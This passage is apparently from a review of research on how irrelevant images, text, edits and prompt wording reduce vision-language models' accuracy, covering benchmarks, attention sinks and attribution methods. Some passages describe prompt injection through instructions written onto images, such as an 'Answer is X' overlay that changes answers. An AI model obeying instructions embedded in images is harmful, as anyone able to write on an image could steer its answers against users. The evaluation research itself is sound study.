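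Five extra images also make the input much longer, which might reduce accuracy whatever they show. To test this, Huynh and colleagues replaced the distractors with black images of the same dimensions. Accuracy then fell by 0.9 points with one image and 3.2 points with five. The content of the distractors accounts for about 10 of the 13.3 points lost with five distractors.

Qwen2.5-VL lost 13.1 points of accuracy when five distractor images were added, and naming the relevant image in the prompt recovered only 2.3 of them. In a separate test, it identified the relevant image at least 81 per cent of the time on every benchmark, and removing the distractors after a correct selection fully restored its accuracy. LLaVA-OneVision identified the relevant image only 26 to 34 per cent of the time, where chance was 17 per cent. Two models can therefore lose accuracy for different reasons, one because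 it uses the wrong image and the other because the extra images interfere with its reading of the right one.

### Images and hints in science questions

In *Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?* (AAAI 2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues tested proprietary and open models on science questions. They generated distracting images (such as landscapes, abstract art and everyday objects) and distracting text (such as irrelevant details and contradictory statements). The resulting benchmark has 8,100 samples. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for some of the models.

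| Model | Access | Unrelated image added | Image inserted beside the original | Text hint added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | open | −5.9 | −4.6 | −7.3 |
| InternVL2-8B | open | −1.0 | −2.7 | −1.2 |
| InternVL2-26B | open | −2.0 | −2.3 | −2.4 |
| LLaVA-7B | open | −3.3 | −2.4 | −5.9 |
| LLaVA-34B | open | −0.6 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | open | −2.3 | +6.6 | −7.0 |
| GPT-4o | proprietary | −0.5 | −2.1 | −2.0 |
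| o4-mini | proprietary | +0.6 | +1.0 | −0.4 |

GPT-4o and LLaVA-34B lost almost exactly the same amount in all three conditions. The smallest LLaVA and InternVL2 models lost more, so comparing GPT-4o only with them would have shown a proprietary advantage that mostly disappears at 34 billion parameters. The o4-mini result is the best overall in the table, but it is unclear which model produced it. Liu and colleagues call the model "GPT-o4 mini" in the text and "GPT-4o mini" in their results table, and these names refer to two different models.

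The results for the inserted image are hard to interpret. Qwen2.5-VL and two reasoning models of the same size all gained more than 6 points in accuracy, and an unrelated picture should not help a model that much. The accuracies before the insertion are all multiples of 0.05 per cent, which fits a set of 2,000 questions, but those after it are not, so the two sets of questions can't have been identical. A difference of one or two points between models in this condition therefore means very little.

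Another problem is that the training data of InternVL2 and LLaVA included the original science benchmark. A model that has memorized an answer will give it regardless of the distractor, so these open models may look more focused than they are.

Liu and colleagues conclude that text is generally more distracting than images. However, many of their hints were false as well as irrelevant, so the comparison is partly between false statements and harmless pictures. In a breakdown for VL-Rethinker, one of the reasoning models, contradictory and misleading hints each lowered its score by about 3 points, irrelevant ones lowered it by 1.3, and non sequiturs did not lower it. All of these losses are smaller than the model's overall loss of 5.8 points, so their order is more informative than their sizes.

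The order also differed on a second benchmark of real-world images. An unrelated image lowered Qwen2-VL's accuracy from 67 to 57 per cent, while extra text lowered it to 62. LLaVA's fell from 56 to 48 per cent with the image and to 54 with the text. GPT-4o's fell from 61 to about 58 per cent in both cases. On this benchmark, a distracting image clearly affected GPT-4o less than the two open models.

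Asking a model to ignore irrelevant information had mixed results. When Liu and colleagues added this instruction, the accuracy of Qwen2-VL-2B with an unrelated image rose from 63.3 to 73.8 per cent. But the unrelated image had not lowered this model's accuracy, so the instruction must have helped in some other way. The larger Qwen2-VL-7B did slightly worse with the instruction.

### Distraction in reasoning models

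*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) introduced Distract-Bench, which adds meaningful but irrelevant visual cues to an image without changing the correct answer. The June 2026 tests covered eight open and two proprietary models and included conventional image corruptions for comparison. Reasoning models handled the corruptions about as well as the non-reasoning models they were based on, but were consistently less robust to the distracting cues. Because a reasoning model has much in common with its base, comparing the two gives better evidence about the effect of reasoning training than comparing unrelated models would. Two proprietary models are too few to support broad conclusions about proprietary models.

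The pattern did not hold on the science questions, where VL-Rethinker and MM-EUREKA, the two open reasoning models, lost no more accuracy than Qwen2.5-VL-7B when Liu and colleagues added an unrelated image, and slightly less when they added a hint. The type of distractor may explain the difference, because a model is less likely to reason from a random landscape than from a plausible but misleading cue in the image.

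*Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) examines how accuracy varies with the length of the reasoning. Visual distractors lowered accuracy without making the reasoning much longer, and more distractors lowered it further. Irrelevant text in the question did lengthen the reasoning, but the same kind of text drawn as an image had an effect like that of a visual distractor. With proprietary models, the number of reasoning tokens may be all a researcher can observe of the reasoning, and a normal count does not show that the model ignored a distracting image.

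### Patches compared with the whole image

A researcher can also remove the surroundings instead of adding distractors. Patel, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *PCRI*, applied the Patch Context Robustness Index to 19 models. The index is based on how a model's performance changes between patches of an image and the full image.

If a model answers 86 per cent of questions correctly from patches and 80 per cent from full images, the six-point drop suggests that the surroundings distracted it. If it answers 65 per cent correctly from patches and 80 per cent from full images, it needed the surroundings. A model with similar scores on both may be good at ignoring irrelevant context, or its gains from useful context may offset its losses from distraction.

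Cropping also changes the resolution. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks the full sales chart until the 2021 bar is about ten pixels wide. If the researcher submits only one quarter of the chart, the bar is about 21 pixels wide. The model may then read the bar more accurately because it is larger, even if the rest of the chart was never a distraction. This affects models that shrink their images far more than models that accept the chart at full size. Cutting the chart into patches can also separate the bar from the axis, which makes the question impossible to answer.

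The choice of dataset matters too. *RCI* introduces a related index that describes datasets instead of models. Most of the 13 benchmarks it examines favour reasoning about local parts of an image, and many also have strong spatial biases. On such a benchmark, good performance on patches may only mean that the questions need little context.

### A proprietary advantage on attention tasks

Weng, Webb and colleagues (2025), in *Caption This, Reason That*, found one of the largest gaps between proprietary and open models. They placed computer-generated everyday objects in the corners of images and asked about one of them, so the model had to ignore the others. The instructions identified the target by category, such as "chair", or by position, such as "top right". In some tasks the model reported a property of the target, and in others it compared two targets.

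| Model | Access | Target identified by category | Target identified by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | proprietary | 87.2% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | proprietary | 71.9% | 68.8% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | open | 64.7% | 60.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | open | 62.0% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | open | 55.9% | 57.5% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | open | 54.3% | 58.7% |
| People | – | 98.8% | 98.8% |

GPT-4o led the best of these open models by 23 points on one type of task and 15 on the other. Weng and colleagues used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and Qwen2.5-VL came out in 2025, so GPT-4o did not have the advantage of being newer. It was still much worse than people at ignoring irrelevant objects. When the instructions gave the target's position, GPT-4o was wrong about 24 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent for people.

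The open models in the table all have about 8 billion parameters or fewer, while OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o. The scores also reflect difficulties other than distraction, because there is no version of each task with the irrelevant objects removed. MiniCPM-V, for example, scored only 39 per cent on simpler perception tasks about location, so it would probably have done badly on many of the attention tasks even without distractors. Testing each model on the same questions with and without the extra objects would give a better estimate of how much those objects reduce its accuracy.

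### Misleading backgrounds

Cho, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?*, used motion capture to animate 86 mimed actions, such as a basketball shot without a ball. They showed each one against a blank background, a matching one (a basketball court) or a misleading one (a living room). They observed that misleading backgrounds harmed open models less than proprietary ones. The table shows the results for the standard character with four answer options.

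| Model | Access | Blank background | Misleading background | Change in correct answers, out of 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | proprietary | 52.3% | 37.2% | −13 |
| GPT-4o mini | proprietary | 41.9% | 37.2% | −4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | open | 39.5% | 32.6% | −6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | open | 34.9% | 27.9% | −6 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | open | 31.4% | 22.1% | −8 |
| Phi-3.5 | open | 29.1% | 31.4% | +2 |

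The proprietary models lost an average of 8.5 answers and the open models lost 4.5, but this difference depends on Gemini 1.5 Flash. GPT-4o mini lost fewer answers than three of the four open models.

The weaker models also had less accuracy to lose, because guessing gives 25 per cent. Gemini lost 55 per cent of its accuracy above that level, GPT-4o mini 28 per cent, Qwen2.5-VL-7B 48 per cent and Qwen2.5-VL-3B 71 per cent. InternVL2.5 fell below 25 per cent. By this measure, the open models were not generally less affected than the proprietary ones.

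When Cho and colleagues repeated the test with a character in a spacesuit, Gemini gave seven fewer correct answers with the misleading background, while GPT-4o mini gave two more. The open models ranged from seven fewer to four more, and the averages for the two groups were about the same. People answered about 99 per cent correctly with every background. The mime test is therefore good evidence that all these models depended on the background, but it gives only weak support to the idea that open models are better at ignoring it.

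### Small edits to the whole image

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested whether answers stay the same when an image shifts by up to 16 pixels, gains or loses a thin border, or rotates by 30 degrees. They tested five open models on NaturalBench, which consists of questions about photographs, and two proprietary models on its first 560 images. For each type of edit, the table gives the share of images on which at least one edit changed the answer.

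| Edit | Five open models | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal shift | 11–24% | 19% | 17% |
| Added border or crop | 11–21% | 18% | 17% |
| Rotation | 14–30% | 15% | 16% |
| Instruction written on the image | 9–28% | 92% | 41% |

Both proprietary models were well within the range of the open models for shifts and borders. They did relatively well on rotation, although rotating an image can change the correct answer to some questions about position.

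The written instructions had a very large effect on GPT-4o. However, some of them told the model what to answer, so the result reflects whether it follows commands in an image as well as whether it can ignore irrelevant pixels. A model that reads the text poorly can't follow those commands. The 92 per cent figure matters for security, because anyone who can write on an image may be able to influence the answer, but using it as a general measure of diffuse sensitivity would be misleading.

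The rates for the other edits may also be too high. Each image received several edits of each type and was counted if any one of them changed the answer. Rosenfeld and colleagues turned sampling off where possible, but a proprietary service can still give different answers to identical inputs, and their comparison does not include repeated submissions of the original image. A more stable model is also not necessarily a better one. LLaVA-1.5-7B, the oldest model tested, had the lowest share of images with any change, at 23 per cent, but it shrinks every image to 336 pixels, so a 16-pixel shift in an image 1,024 pixels wide becomes about five pixels.

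### Changes in prompt wording

Models can also respond to irrelevant details of the question. Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025), in *Promptception*, gave eight open and two proprietary models the same multiple-choice questions with 61 different prompts. Accuracy varied more with the prompt for the proprietary models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, than for the open ones. Ismithdeen and colleagues attribute this to the proprietary models following instructions more closely.

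Some of the prompts make that explanation plausible. One is an instruction to act as a careless student who overlooks visual details, and another includes a suggested probability that option A is correct. A model that follows such prompts will vary in accuracy even if it isn't distracted. Also, on a benchmark of video questions, the open models answered all 4,000 questions but the proprietary models answered only 100, so chance had a larger effect on the proprietary results.

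Prompt wording can change the outcome of a comparison. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions, GPT-4o scored 53.5 per cent with the simplest prompt, almost six points behind the open InternVL2.5-38B at 59.3 per cent. When the scores were averaged across prompts, excluding the best and worst, the models were nearly tied at 57.8 and 57.9 per cent. The experiment did not alter the images, so it provides no direct evidence about focus, but a comparison of focus that uses a single prompt could be similarly misleading.

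### How hidden reasoning can create a divide

The results so far for individual proprietary models come from those released in 2024 and 2025. A more recent test shows how much a comparison can depend on reasoning settings. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Chenhao Zhang, 2026) asked 15 open models and six frontier models accessed through services which of two overlapping shapes was in front. On a harder set of images, with thin overlaps, low contrast, blur and extra shapes as distractors, the frontier models' accuracy ranged from 60.1 per cent for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to 96.7 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.2 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 91.3 per cent. Two of the better small open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Molmo-7B, scored about 55 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

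The models were not working under the same conditions, which complicates the services' apparently large advantage. Chenhao Zhang asked for direct answers without visible reasoning. The open models chose an answer immediately, but the services still generated hidden reasoning on 51.7 to 100 per cent of calls, depending on the model and the images.

Even the lowest reasoning settings did not make conditions equal across models. At those settings, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did no reasoning, but on the hard images GPT-6 Astra still reasoned on 29 per cent of calls and Claude Opus 5.5 on 90 per cent. Gemini 4 Argon did not accept the lowest setting.

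Another experiment tested whether the models would notice a change in the image after describing it. Each model first described an image and gave an answer. Chenhao Zhang removed the conclusion from the description, put the rest back into the conversation as the model's earlier reply, and asked for the answer again. In some cases the image was the original, v. In others it was a twin, v′, with the other shape in front. With a for the correct answer to the original image, the effect of the image is

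$$E = 100 \times \big[P(a \mid v) - P(a \mid v')\big].$$

The score ranges from 0 for a model that repeats its earlier description whatever the image shows to 100 for a model that always follows the image. The table compares this score with the effect when the model wrote a new description for each image.

| Model | Reasoning when answering about the twin | Effect with a new description | Effect with the old description |
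|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | not reported by the service | 95.3 | 92.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | on nearly every call | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | on every call | 72.7 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | off | 58.0 | 1.3 |
| HY4 | off on most calls | 44.0 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | off | 21.3 | 2.7 |

With the old description in the conversation, three models followed the new image and three almost completely ignored it. On an easier set of images, seven small open models also ignored the new image, with effects between 2.0 and 8.9. A study would therefore have found a striking difference between proprietary and open models if it had included only Claude, GPT and Gemini, but almost none if it had included only the other three services.

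The split between the models appears to match the reasoning setting, but this can't be confirmed because the Gemini service did not report its reasoning tokens. The experiment therefore can't show whether the first three models did better because of differences in training or because they reasoned before answering. GPT-6 Astra's results provide limited evidence. On 59 pairs of easier images, it used no reasoning for either image and still followed the change every time. On five pairs of hard images, also without reasoning, it gave the same answer to both images in each pair. These are not random samples, however, because GPT-6 Astra determined when to reason.

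This experiment changed the relevant part of the image. The same confusion could affect a distractor test, though it is hard to predict in which direction. Reasoning might help a model check which object the question refers to or, as Distract-Bench suggests, give it more opportunities to use a misleading cue.

### Other differences that come with access

Releasing a model's weights doesn't change how it processes an image, so any difference in focus between two models must come from something else, such as their size, training, image processing or reasoning. Training can make a large difference even when a model's size and the public's access to its weights stay the same. Huynh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL to give similar answer probabilities with and without distracting images. With five distractors, its circular accuracy rose by an average of 16 points, and its performance on single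 images did not fall.

Models process the same image file at different resolutions, so a small target may share a visual token with a distractor in one model but not in another. A service may also process the image or the prompt in undisclosed ways.

Even recent tests often leave some of these settings unmatched. *CueClash* (2026), a November test of spatial judgements, used low reasoning effort for the frontier models and each provider's default for the others. This is a reasonable way to control costs, but it makes it hard to tell whether differences between the groups come from the models or the settings.

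*Geometric Parrots* (2026) compares ten recent models on spatial and physical reasoning as visual noise increases. At the highest noise level, accuracy fell by 6.1 points for Claude Opus 5, 2.4 for Grok 4.6, 1.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.1 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Because the noise affects relevant and irrelevant pixels alike, these results measure robustness more than focus, but they show that current proprietary models can differ considerably. Proprietary models also differed considerably when Zhu and colleagues edited irrelevant regions in May 2026.

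### What a matched comparison would need

A better comparison would use images small enough that no service shrinks them and targets large enough for the lowest-resolution model to read. Every model would answer the same questions with no distractor, a blank distractor and a real one. For some questions, researchers would also edit the relevant part of the picture to identify models that ignore the image. They would repeat each submission, use several prompts, and report harmful and helpful flips as well as accuracy.

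The test would have two parts, one with reasoning off and one with reasoning on, with similar limits on the length of each model's reasoning. Models whose reasoning can't be switched off would appear only in the second part. Counting the reasoning tokens in each response would show whether the setting had worked.

The open group should include several sizes of the same model to show the effect of size, and the models in both groups should have been released within the same few months. The researcher could also run one open model both locally and through a hosting service. If the answers differ by more than random variation, the cause is the service, not the weights. Training data and the size of proprietary models would still be unknown, so the results would describe the tested models without fully explaining why the groups differ.

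The comparison would also need many models. In Zhu and colleagues' test, irrelevant edits changed 2, 25 and 40 per cent of the answers from the three proprietary models, a standard deviation of about 19 points. If s is the standard deviation between models in each group and m is the number of models per group, the standard error of the difference between the group averages is

$$\mathrm{SE} = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}}.$$

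With s at 19 and ten models in each group, the standard error is 8.5 points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 17 points either way. With three models in each group, it is 15.5 points, and even a difference of 30 points could be due to the choice of models. Thousands of extra images would make each model's score more precise but would hardly narrow the confidence interval.

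## What the inner workings of open models show

Tests of a model's outputs can show that a new logo changes the sales figure the model reports, but not how. In an open model, researchers can follow information from one stage to the next, cut particular connections and see what happens to the answer. Most of these experiments use models with 12 billion parameters or fewer, so they are better evidence of how irrelevant content can affect an answer than of how often it does in the largest systems.

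### How an irrelevant pixel reaches the answer

Unrelated pixels start to mix before the model runs. When LLaVA-1.5 shrinks the sales chart from 1,920 pixels wide to 336, each new pixel combines about 33 old ones. A new pixel on the edge of the 2021 bar might be 40 per cent bar and 60 per cent background. Changing the background from white (brightness 255) to light grey (200) would make that pixel 33 levels darker, although the bar has not changed. Tiling can spread an edit further if the edit changes the number of tiles.

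The image encoder then mixes information between patches. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) explains that attention in a vision transformer lets each patch draw on all the others, while attention in the language model lets a token draw only on earlier tokens. Visual tokens usually enter the language model row by row, so in the language model the tokens for the 2021 bar can pick up information from the logo above them, but not the reverse. The question usually comes after the image, so its tokens can draw on all the visual tokens.

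After this mixing, the token at the bar's position may contain information about more than the bar, and it may have lost some information about the bar itself. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that a visual token may stop encoding the content of its own patch. The paper proposes extra training that, for example, pushes the token for a patch showing a cat towards the word "cat".

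Unless a developer adds a step that discards surplus tokens, the language model reads all of them. It does so through attention. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, give the standard formula, which in simplified notation is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\!\big(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\big)}{\sum_{m} \exp\!\big(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}\big)}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j.$$

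Here i is the token the model is updating, such as the last token before the answer, and j is a token it can read. The model compares the query vector q of token i with the key vector k of each token j. Both vectors have d entries. A closer match gives a larger weight α. The output o is the sum of the value vectors v, each multiplied by its weight. The weights add up to 1 and none is exactly zero, so every irrelevant token contributes something. The model repeats this calculation in many parallel units, called heads, in every layer.

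### Many weak tokens against one strong token

Suppose the 2021 bar fills a single visual token and the chart has 2,000 irrelevant tokens, about as many as Qwen3-VL produces. Each irrelevant token has a score (the exponent in the formula) of 0. The relevant token's value pushes the model towards "38" with a strength of 1, and each irrelevant token's value pushes it towards "41" with a strength of 0.25.

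| Score of the relevant token | Weight of the relevant token | Combined weight of the other 2,000 | Net push towards "38" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16.8% | 83.2% | −0.04 |
| 7 | 35.4% | 64.6% | +0.19 |
| 8 | 59.8% | 40.2% | +0.50 |

With a score of 6, the relevant token has about 400 times the weight of any other token, but the irrelevant tokens together outweigh it and the model favours 41. Raising the score to 8 reverses this, so a fairly small improvement in how well the query matches the relevant key can greatly improve focus.

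The example assumes the worst case, in which all the irrelevant tokens push in the same direction. If their pushes were random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, they would mostly cancel. At a score of 6, their total would typically be about 0.02, compared with 0.17 from the relevant token. A change that affects the whole background in the same way is therefore more dangerous than small, scattered changes.

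A corner logo has even less influence in this example. It covers about 16 tokens in Qwen3-VL, which would have a combined weight of 0.3 per cent when the relevant token scores 8. To cancel the push towards 38, their values would have to be about 150 times as strong as the bar's. If a logo changes the answer, its tokens must attract unusually high weights, its effects must build up over many heads and layers, or the model must already have been close to another answer.

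Some evidence suggests that an irrelevant input changes a model's answer more easily when another answer is a close second. *MoGround* (2026) tested irrelevant captions, not irrelevant pixels, and measured how far ahead the model's preferred answer was before the caption appeared. This margin predicted which answers the caption would change, with an AUROC of 0.87 on one set of questions and 0.92 on another. (AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) If the same is true of images, an irrelevant edit will mostly change answers that had only a small lead before the edit.

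### Background tokens that attract attention

In real models, some irrelevant tokens receive far more weight than in the example. Researchers call a token an attention sink if it receives a large share of attention whatever the question. Sinks can arise in the image encoder or in the language model, and the two kinds carry different information.

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues studied sinks in image encoders in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023). In DINOv2, about 2.4 per cent of the tokens had vectors far longer than the rest. These tokens tended to appear in patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background. To find out what the tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers that each received only one token from the image.

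| What the classifier had to predict | Accuracy from an ordinary token | Accuracy from an unusually long token |
|---|---|---|
| The token's position in the image | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| The image's category in ImageNet | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| The type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| The species of bird | 18.6% | 84.9% |

A token from an empty patch of sky thus carried little information about its own position but a lot about the aircraft elsewhere in the photograph. Darcet and colleagues suggest that large encoders learn to recognise uninformative patches and reuse their tokens to store information about the whole image. The unusually long tokens disappeared when they trained encoders with registers, a few extra tokens that belong to no patch. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) later traced the long tokens to the activations of particular neurons and achieved a similar effect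 without retraining by editing those activations.

Encoder sinks also affect the language model. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Luo and colleagues found three to five of them in a typical image, and each received about seven times as much attention as an ordinary visual token. They tested 600 image-question pairs, giving the language model either only the encoder sinks or only the other tokens. The sinks alone worked well for questions about simple scenes as a whole. For questions about local details in complex images, removing the sinks improved performance. So a summary of the whole image can interfere with answering a question about one part of it. This interference is a plausible cause of diffuse sensitivity.

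Sinks that arise in the language model are mostly harmless. Kang and colleagues identified them in LLaVA-1.5 by their very large values in two dimensions, the same two that mark sinks in the text-only model it is built on. Blocking attention from text tokens to these visual tokens had little effect on performance, while blocking it to the same number of random visual tokens caused a significant drop.

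The formula explains how a token can receive a lot of attention but contribute little. If its value vector is close to zero, even a weight of 0.5 adds almost nothing to the output. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) measured this in ten open models and found substantial sinks in seven. In four of these, at the layer where the sinks were strongest, they received 29 to 77 per cent of the attention within the image but supplied only 3 to 16 per cent of the attention output. Removing them changed accuracy by at most three percentage points. The freed attention went mainly to a sink among the text tokens, and the object in question gained none.

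The other three were versions of Gemma 4, where removing the visual sinks did change the model's output. Most of Gemma 4's layers can attend only to a limited stretch of recent tokens, so the question often can't reach the text sink, and a few image tokens with values of ordinary size act as sinks instead. A heavily weighted background token may therefore affect the output of one open model but not another.

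### From the distractor to the question

An irrelevant image could affect the answer directly, through the final token's attention to it, or indirectly, by first changing how the model represents the question. Huynh and colleagues looked for the route in Qwen2.5-VL, using distractor images that had lowered its accuracy. They used attention knockout, which sets the weight of chosen connections to zero and leaves the rest of the model intact. They found that one route for the interference was through middle-layer connections from the distractor's tokens to the text tokens. In the sales example, information from the beach photograph would alter the model's representation of "What were sales in 2021?", and the model would then use that altered representation to answer. This helps explain why the model could identify the relevant image and still answer incorrectly.

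In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) found that the route visual information takes through a model depends on the task. They took pairs of images for which the same question had different answers, and copied the internal states of the text tokens from one image's run into the other's. If the answer changed to the one for the image the states came from, the model was using visual information stored in the text tokens. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-4B.

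| Task | Images | Answers that followed the text tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Name an object | synthetic | 0% |
| Name an object | photographs | 3% |
| Give an object's position in the image | synthetic | 0% |
| Give an object's position in the image | photographs | 90% |
| Give the position of one object relative to another | synthetic | 98% |
| Give the position of one object relative to another | photographs | 91% |

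Information about an object's position took a different route through the model for photographs than for simple drawings. Salazar and colleagues suggest that photographs contain distractors, so the model may need to pick out the object before it can work out its position. If this is right, more of the relevant information passes through the text tokens when an image is cluttered, and those tokens are where Huynh and colleagues found interference from irrelevant images.

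A knockout shows whether a model can manage without a connection, which may differ from whether it normally uses it. In the study, Qwen3-VL normally named objects by reading the image tokens directly, but blocking that route hardly changed its accuracy because it could get the same information from the text tokens. Similarly, a connection could carry irrelevant content from distractors even if blocking it makes no difference, because another connection could take over.

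The training that made Qwen2.5-VL's answers more consistent whether or not distractors were present also reduced attention from the question's tokens to the distractor images in the middle layers, even though the training objective did not restrict attention. This is separate support for the route that Huynh and colleagues identified, because attention would be expected to fall if that route had been causing errors. The drop could also be a side effect of some other change.

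Total attention to an image is a poor measure of distraction. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* reports that the first visual distractor raised the image's share of attention from 0.96 to 2.04 per cent. Adding up to three more left that share about the same, but accuracy continued to fall. The paper concludes that extra distractors change which details the model extracts. Only about a quarter of the reasoning texts mentioned a visual distractor, so a distractor can influence an answer without appearing in the model's written reasoning.

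### Why an unrelated image does more harm than noise

In the 13-model experiment from *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, an unrelated image lowered accuracy by a median of 5.0 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for noise. This is some evidence that the content of an irrelevant image affects accuracy, and not only the presence of extra tokens.

As a control, shuffling the order of the correct image's visual tokens changed accuracy by a median of only 0.8 points, so it is unlikely that the models were simply reacting to any disturbance of the tokens. The small change also suggests that token order mattered little for these questions, perhaps because the encoder had already mixed positional information into each token or because few of the questions depended on position.

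The paper locates the harm in the same directions of the internal representation that carry information from the correct image. That would make irrelevant content hard to filter out, because removing those directions would also remove the evidence. The measured effect is modest, though, and some models may lose much more or less than the median. Because the experiment replaced the correct image, it does not show how much an irrelevant image would matter alongside the relevant one.

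### Internal changes behind an unchanged answer

An irrelevant edit to an image can change a model's internal state without changing its answer. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) describes this as hidden instability. The vectors inside the model shift, but not enough to make another answer the most probable. A model with a flip rate of zero can therefore still change considerably inside.

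Drift isn't necessarily a fault. The encoder normally processes the image without the question, so its output should change when a logo is added. If the language model then gives the logo little weight, the model is still focused in the way that matters to a user. Drift becomes a problem when it reduces the correct answer's lead over the alternatives, because a second small edit might then change the answer. Log-probabilities measure that risk better than the distance between internal vectors, much of which may be unrelated to the answer.

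The same paper separates several reasons why text pasted onto an image changes answers. An overlay that stated an answer, such as "Answer is X", changed 19.2 per cent of answers, compared with 6.4 per cent for random text and 4.3 per cent for an empty box. About two-thirds of the first overlay's effect (12.8 of the 19.2 points) therefore depended on what the text meant. The paper treats this as prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in its input. The empty box is closer to an ordinary irrelevant edit, but it can also cover relevant content, and some of its 4.3 per cent may be run-to-run variation.

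As in the benchmarks described earlier, many of the changes cancelled out. Shifting the image made 694 correct answers wrong and 618 wrong answers correct, while rotation made 390 answers wrong and 262 correct. The overlays that showed an answer corrected more answers than they made wrong, because they never showed the model's original answer and so sometimes showed the correct one when the model had been wrong.

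### Masks optimised with gradients

Using gradients to find the influential parts of an image is faster than moving a black square across it. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* uses gradients to study LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-OneVision and Cambrian. Its method first selects which words of the answer to explain. In "Sales in 2021 were 38 million", the model could predict "were" from the grammar, so the image has little effect on it. For each token after the first, the method compares the log-probability given the original image with that given a fully blurred one, and keeps the tokens with the largest drop. The score f is the sum of the log-probabilities of these tokens.

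The method then searches for a mask M with a value between 0 and 1 at each point of the image. A value of 1 keeps the original pixel and 0 replaces it with the blurred version. With I for the image and Ĩ for its blurred copy, the masked image is

$$\Phi(M) = I \odot M + \tilde{I} \odot (1-M),$$

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The mask is the one that minimises

$$f(\Phi(M)) - f(\Phi(1-M)) + g(M).$$

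The first term favours a mask that makes the original answer unlikely by blurring the evidence for it. The second reverses the mask and favours one that makes the answer likely when only the selected parts are sharp. The term g penalises masks that blur a large area or have ragged edges. The search uses gradients to adjust every part of the mask at once, and takes about 7.4 seconds per image.

The paper checks its maps with deletion and insertion scores. Deletion removes pixels in order of importance and measures the area under the curve of the model's score. A good map makes the score fall quickly, so a low value is better. Insertion starts from the blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so a high value is better. The table gives results on MMVP, a set of questions about fine visual distinctions. Grad-CAM is an older gradient method.

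| Model | Grad-CAM, deletion | Optimised mask, deletion | Grad-CAM, insertion | Optimised mask, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.679 | 0.366 | 0.441 | 0.811 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.341 | 0.305 | 0.501 | 0.778 |
| Cambrian-8B | 0.416 | 0.375 | 0.513 | 0.657 |

The optimised masks did better for every model, but the search optimises almost the same quantities that the scores measure, which gives it an advantage. The maps cover only the questions for which blurring clearly affected every model's answers, which were 34 to 47 per cent of the total, depending on the benchmark. The results therefore describe where the models find evidence when they use the image, not how often they use it.

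Focus and correctness did not always go together. The researchers judged, for 100 randomly chosen examples, whether the highlighted region was where a person would expect to find the evidence. On questions about the scene as a whole, the models tended to answer correctly and highlight plausible regions. On spatial and reasoning questions, they often highlighted the right region but answered incorrectly. Cambrian did well at counting, although its regions often looked wrong to a person. The judgements were subjective and the sample was small, but the examples clearly show that a model can find the right bar in a chart and still misread its height.

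The paper also compared models that differed mainly in the language model or mainly in how they process images. LLaVA-OneVision's deletion score hardly changed as the language model grew from 0.5 to 7 and then 72 billion parameters (0.313, 0.305 and 0.304). The score differed much more between LLaVA-1.5 (0.366) and Mini-Gemini (0.474), which have the same 7-billion-parameter language model but different vision designs. Overall, the effect of vision architecture was statistically significant (p = 0.0008), but the effect of language-model size was not (p = 0.121).

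The finding is a reason not to assume that a larger language model will be more focused, but a p-value of 0.121 isn't evidence that size has no effect, and models with different vision designs usually differ in training as well. Larger models often lost less accuracy to distractors in the benchmarks described earlier, possibly because they make better use of evidence from the same parts of the image.

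### How the question's format affects focus

A model's focus can also change with the format of the question. *Tinted Frames* (Fan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) rewrote about 10,000 questions from a general benchmark and 300 from one about small details, so that each had open-ended, yes/no and multiple-choice versions. It then measured how much attention reached the relevant object using attention rollout, which combines the weights from all layers to include indirect routes.

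On the general benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the relevant object 19 per cent of its attention with open-ended questions, but about 12 per cent with yes/no questions and 13 per cent with multiple choice. On the benchmark about small details, the share fell by roughly half. The remaining attention also became more spread out. The gap between formats appeared in the middle layers (around 12 to 22) and continued to the last layer. Changing the question had about three times as much effect as changing only the instruction after it, such as "Answer with Yes or No".

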